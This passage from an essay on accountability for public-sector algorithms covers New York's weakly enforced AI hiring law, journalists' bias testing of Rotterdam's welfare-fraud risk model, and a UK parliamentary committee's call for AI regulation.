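The department was supposed to make up for this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found mishandled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. They checked 32 companies and identified 17 possible violations, while the department had found one. The department has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises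 Improvements*. DLA Piper warned employers in January 2026 to prepare for tougher enforcement, and *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* still predicted it in April.

Critics of New York's law have a stronger case than those who think the law was workable but weakly enforced, though some of this evidence supports the second view. Somebody did hold the enforcer to account, as Loi and Spielkamp think any system of indirect accountability requires, and better reviews would catch more cases like the 17. But better reviews won't reach employers who have decided the law doesn't apply to them unless inspectors can examine that decision too. The city could require every large employer that uses screening software to register it and state why the law does or doesn't cover it, so that the department at least has a list to check.

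### Rotterdam's model in outsiders' hands

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of breaking the rules, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The model, which the consultancy Accenture helped build, combined 500 decision trees and used 315 features, including age, sex, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

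Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how journalists obtained Rotterdam's model. They asked public bodies across Europe for similar systems, and after nearly two years of requests and negotiation, only Rotterdam had released the trained model as well as the code. The city withheld the training data on privacy grounds and instead sent charts summarising each feature. The file with the charts also contained the underlying records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. Rotterdam said this should not have happened and asked the journalists to delete the records.

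The journalists made two copies of the records, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and ran both through the model. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to land in the high-risk group. In the same kind of test, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to land there as people with good Dutch. Changing several features together had a larger effect. The model flagged more than five times as many people when the records described them all as migrant mothers as when they described them all as single Dutch men.

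Ordinary statistics would have hidden part of the effect of sex on the model's scores. In the real records, women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only the recorded sex from male to female raised the average score by almost 0.02. Other features that differ between men and women partly cancelled the effect. In a set of artificial records, the model flagged slightly more men, even though being a woman raised a person's score. An investigator needs to be able to run the model to discover this.

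The model was also inaccurate. Rotterdam evaluated it and found it 50 per cent better than choosing people at random. Random checks had found some breach of the rules in about 21 per cent of cases. If the 50 per cent figure refers to breaches found, only about 32 of every 100 people flagged had broken a rule, often by mistake. Age affected the score more than any other factor, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

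Even so, the journalists couldn't say whether the model made more errors about women or migrants, because Rotterdam withheld the results of past investigations. Some groups might have broken the rules more often, or investigators might have looked at them more closely. In Amsterdam the same organisation got an answer with less personal data. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that its staff wrote the tests, and city officials ran them on the real records and shared only the totals, which covered eight demographic splits, including sex, citizenship and parenthood, before and after reweighting. The journalists had to place some trust in the city, since it could have invented numbers and did fail to reproduce some of its earlier results exactly. The proofs that Kroll and colleagues proposed could reduce the need for that trust.

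### What the disclosure in Rotterdam achieved

MIT Technology Review writes that the journalists' 2023 investigation eventually forced Rotterdam to suspend the model. Lighthouse Reports, which carried out the investigation, says the city suspended the model in mid-2021, more than a year before Lighthouse received it. By then government-backed auditors had warned that some of the data could produce biased results and that residents couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them, according to the WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city also says its own tests found bias that it could not remove after changing the features four times. This is evidence for the sufficiency view, because official auditors and the city reached the main conclusion without any public release.

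The disclosure still achieved things the auditors hadn't. It let the public see how large the disparities were, and it showed that Rotterdam's code included a test for over-represented groups, which the city admitted it had not used. That admission fits poorly with the city's account of careful internal testing. The disclosure also allowed other experts to work on the case. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, chose Rotterdam partly because the released documents gave an unusual amount of information about its model.

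An independent committee convened by the nonprofit Algorithm Audit would allow cities to profile welfare recipients under strict conditions, provided they can explain the selection from start to finish. It judged Rotterdam's type of model too complex for that. The committee would permit age and missed appointments as features, but not sex, postcode, poor literacy, number of children or a professional appearance. Amsterdam's Participation Council had called the use of age discriminatory. Such disagreements are a good reason to publish the list of features, since residents can argue about it without technical help.

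Under a strict version of the sufficiency view, the journalists would not have received the model, because they had no official mandate and the auditors were already at work. The Rotterdam case suggests that this view is too narrow. Reporters and researchers should be able to run a public body's model and get its error rates by group, even after an official auditor has examined it. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that most municipalities are much less forthcoming than Rotterdam, which gave reporters key information by mistake. But the case doesn't support releasing everyone's records, because the artificial data gave mostly similar results and the accidental release is the sort of privacy breach that de Laat feared.

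Rotterdam also did not extend its openness about the old model to its successor. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) covers a new algorithm for re-examining welfare recipients, which was then in its pilot phase. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it wanted the redesigned system to be as transparent as possible, but declined to share details during development.

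### Opacity and remedy in the United Kingdom

Rotterdam's welfare recipients could hardly contest a score they didn't know about. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes the same problem in Britain. After ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions, the committee found that people often don't know AI is affecting their rights, and that the systems' opacity makes it unclear why they produced a given result. Its examples include profiling prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

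The committee accepts that many existing laws may apply to such systems, and that many regulators deal with some of the harms. But no single body coordinates the regulators, and the committee expects gaps between them to leave people without redress. It also thinks developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. Nissenbaum makes a similar complaint about ownership without liability. The committee wants a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions.

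The government has concentrated on AI's benefits for economic growth, though it has taken some steps on risks such as those to national security. The committee replies that protecting rights does not have to hold back growth where organisations can use AI safely. Its case for a remedy seems stronger than its case for any particular institution. New York had a dedicated law and an agency to enforce it, but the agency missed most of the problems that another auditor found. A British regulator would need the staff to inspect systems and the power to find out who is using them.

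Moving responsibility towards developers would help a small employer that buys a screening tool it can't examine. It would matter less in Amsterdam, where the city built its own model, or in Rotterdam, where the model was retrained every year on data from the city's own investigations. The committee's principle that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm fits these cases better than always holding the supplier responsible. But the committee can only recommend such a law. Unless Parliament passes one, people who suspect that a system has harmed them will have to find out for themselves whether an organisation used it and which regulator, if any, will take their complaint.
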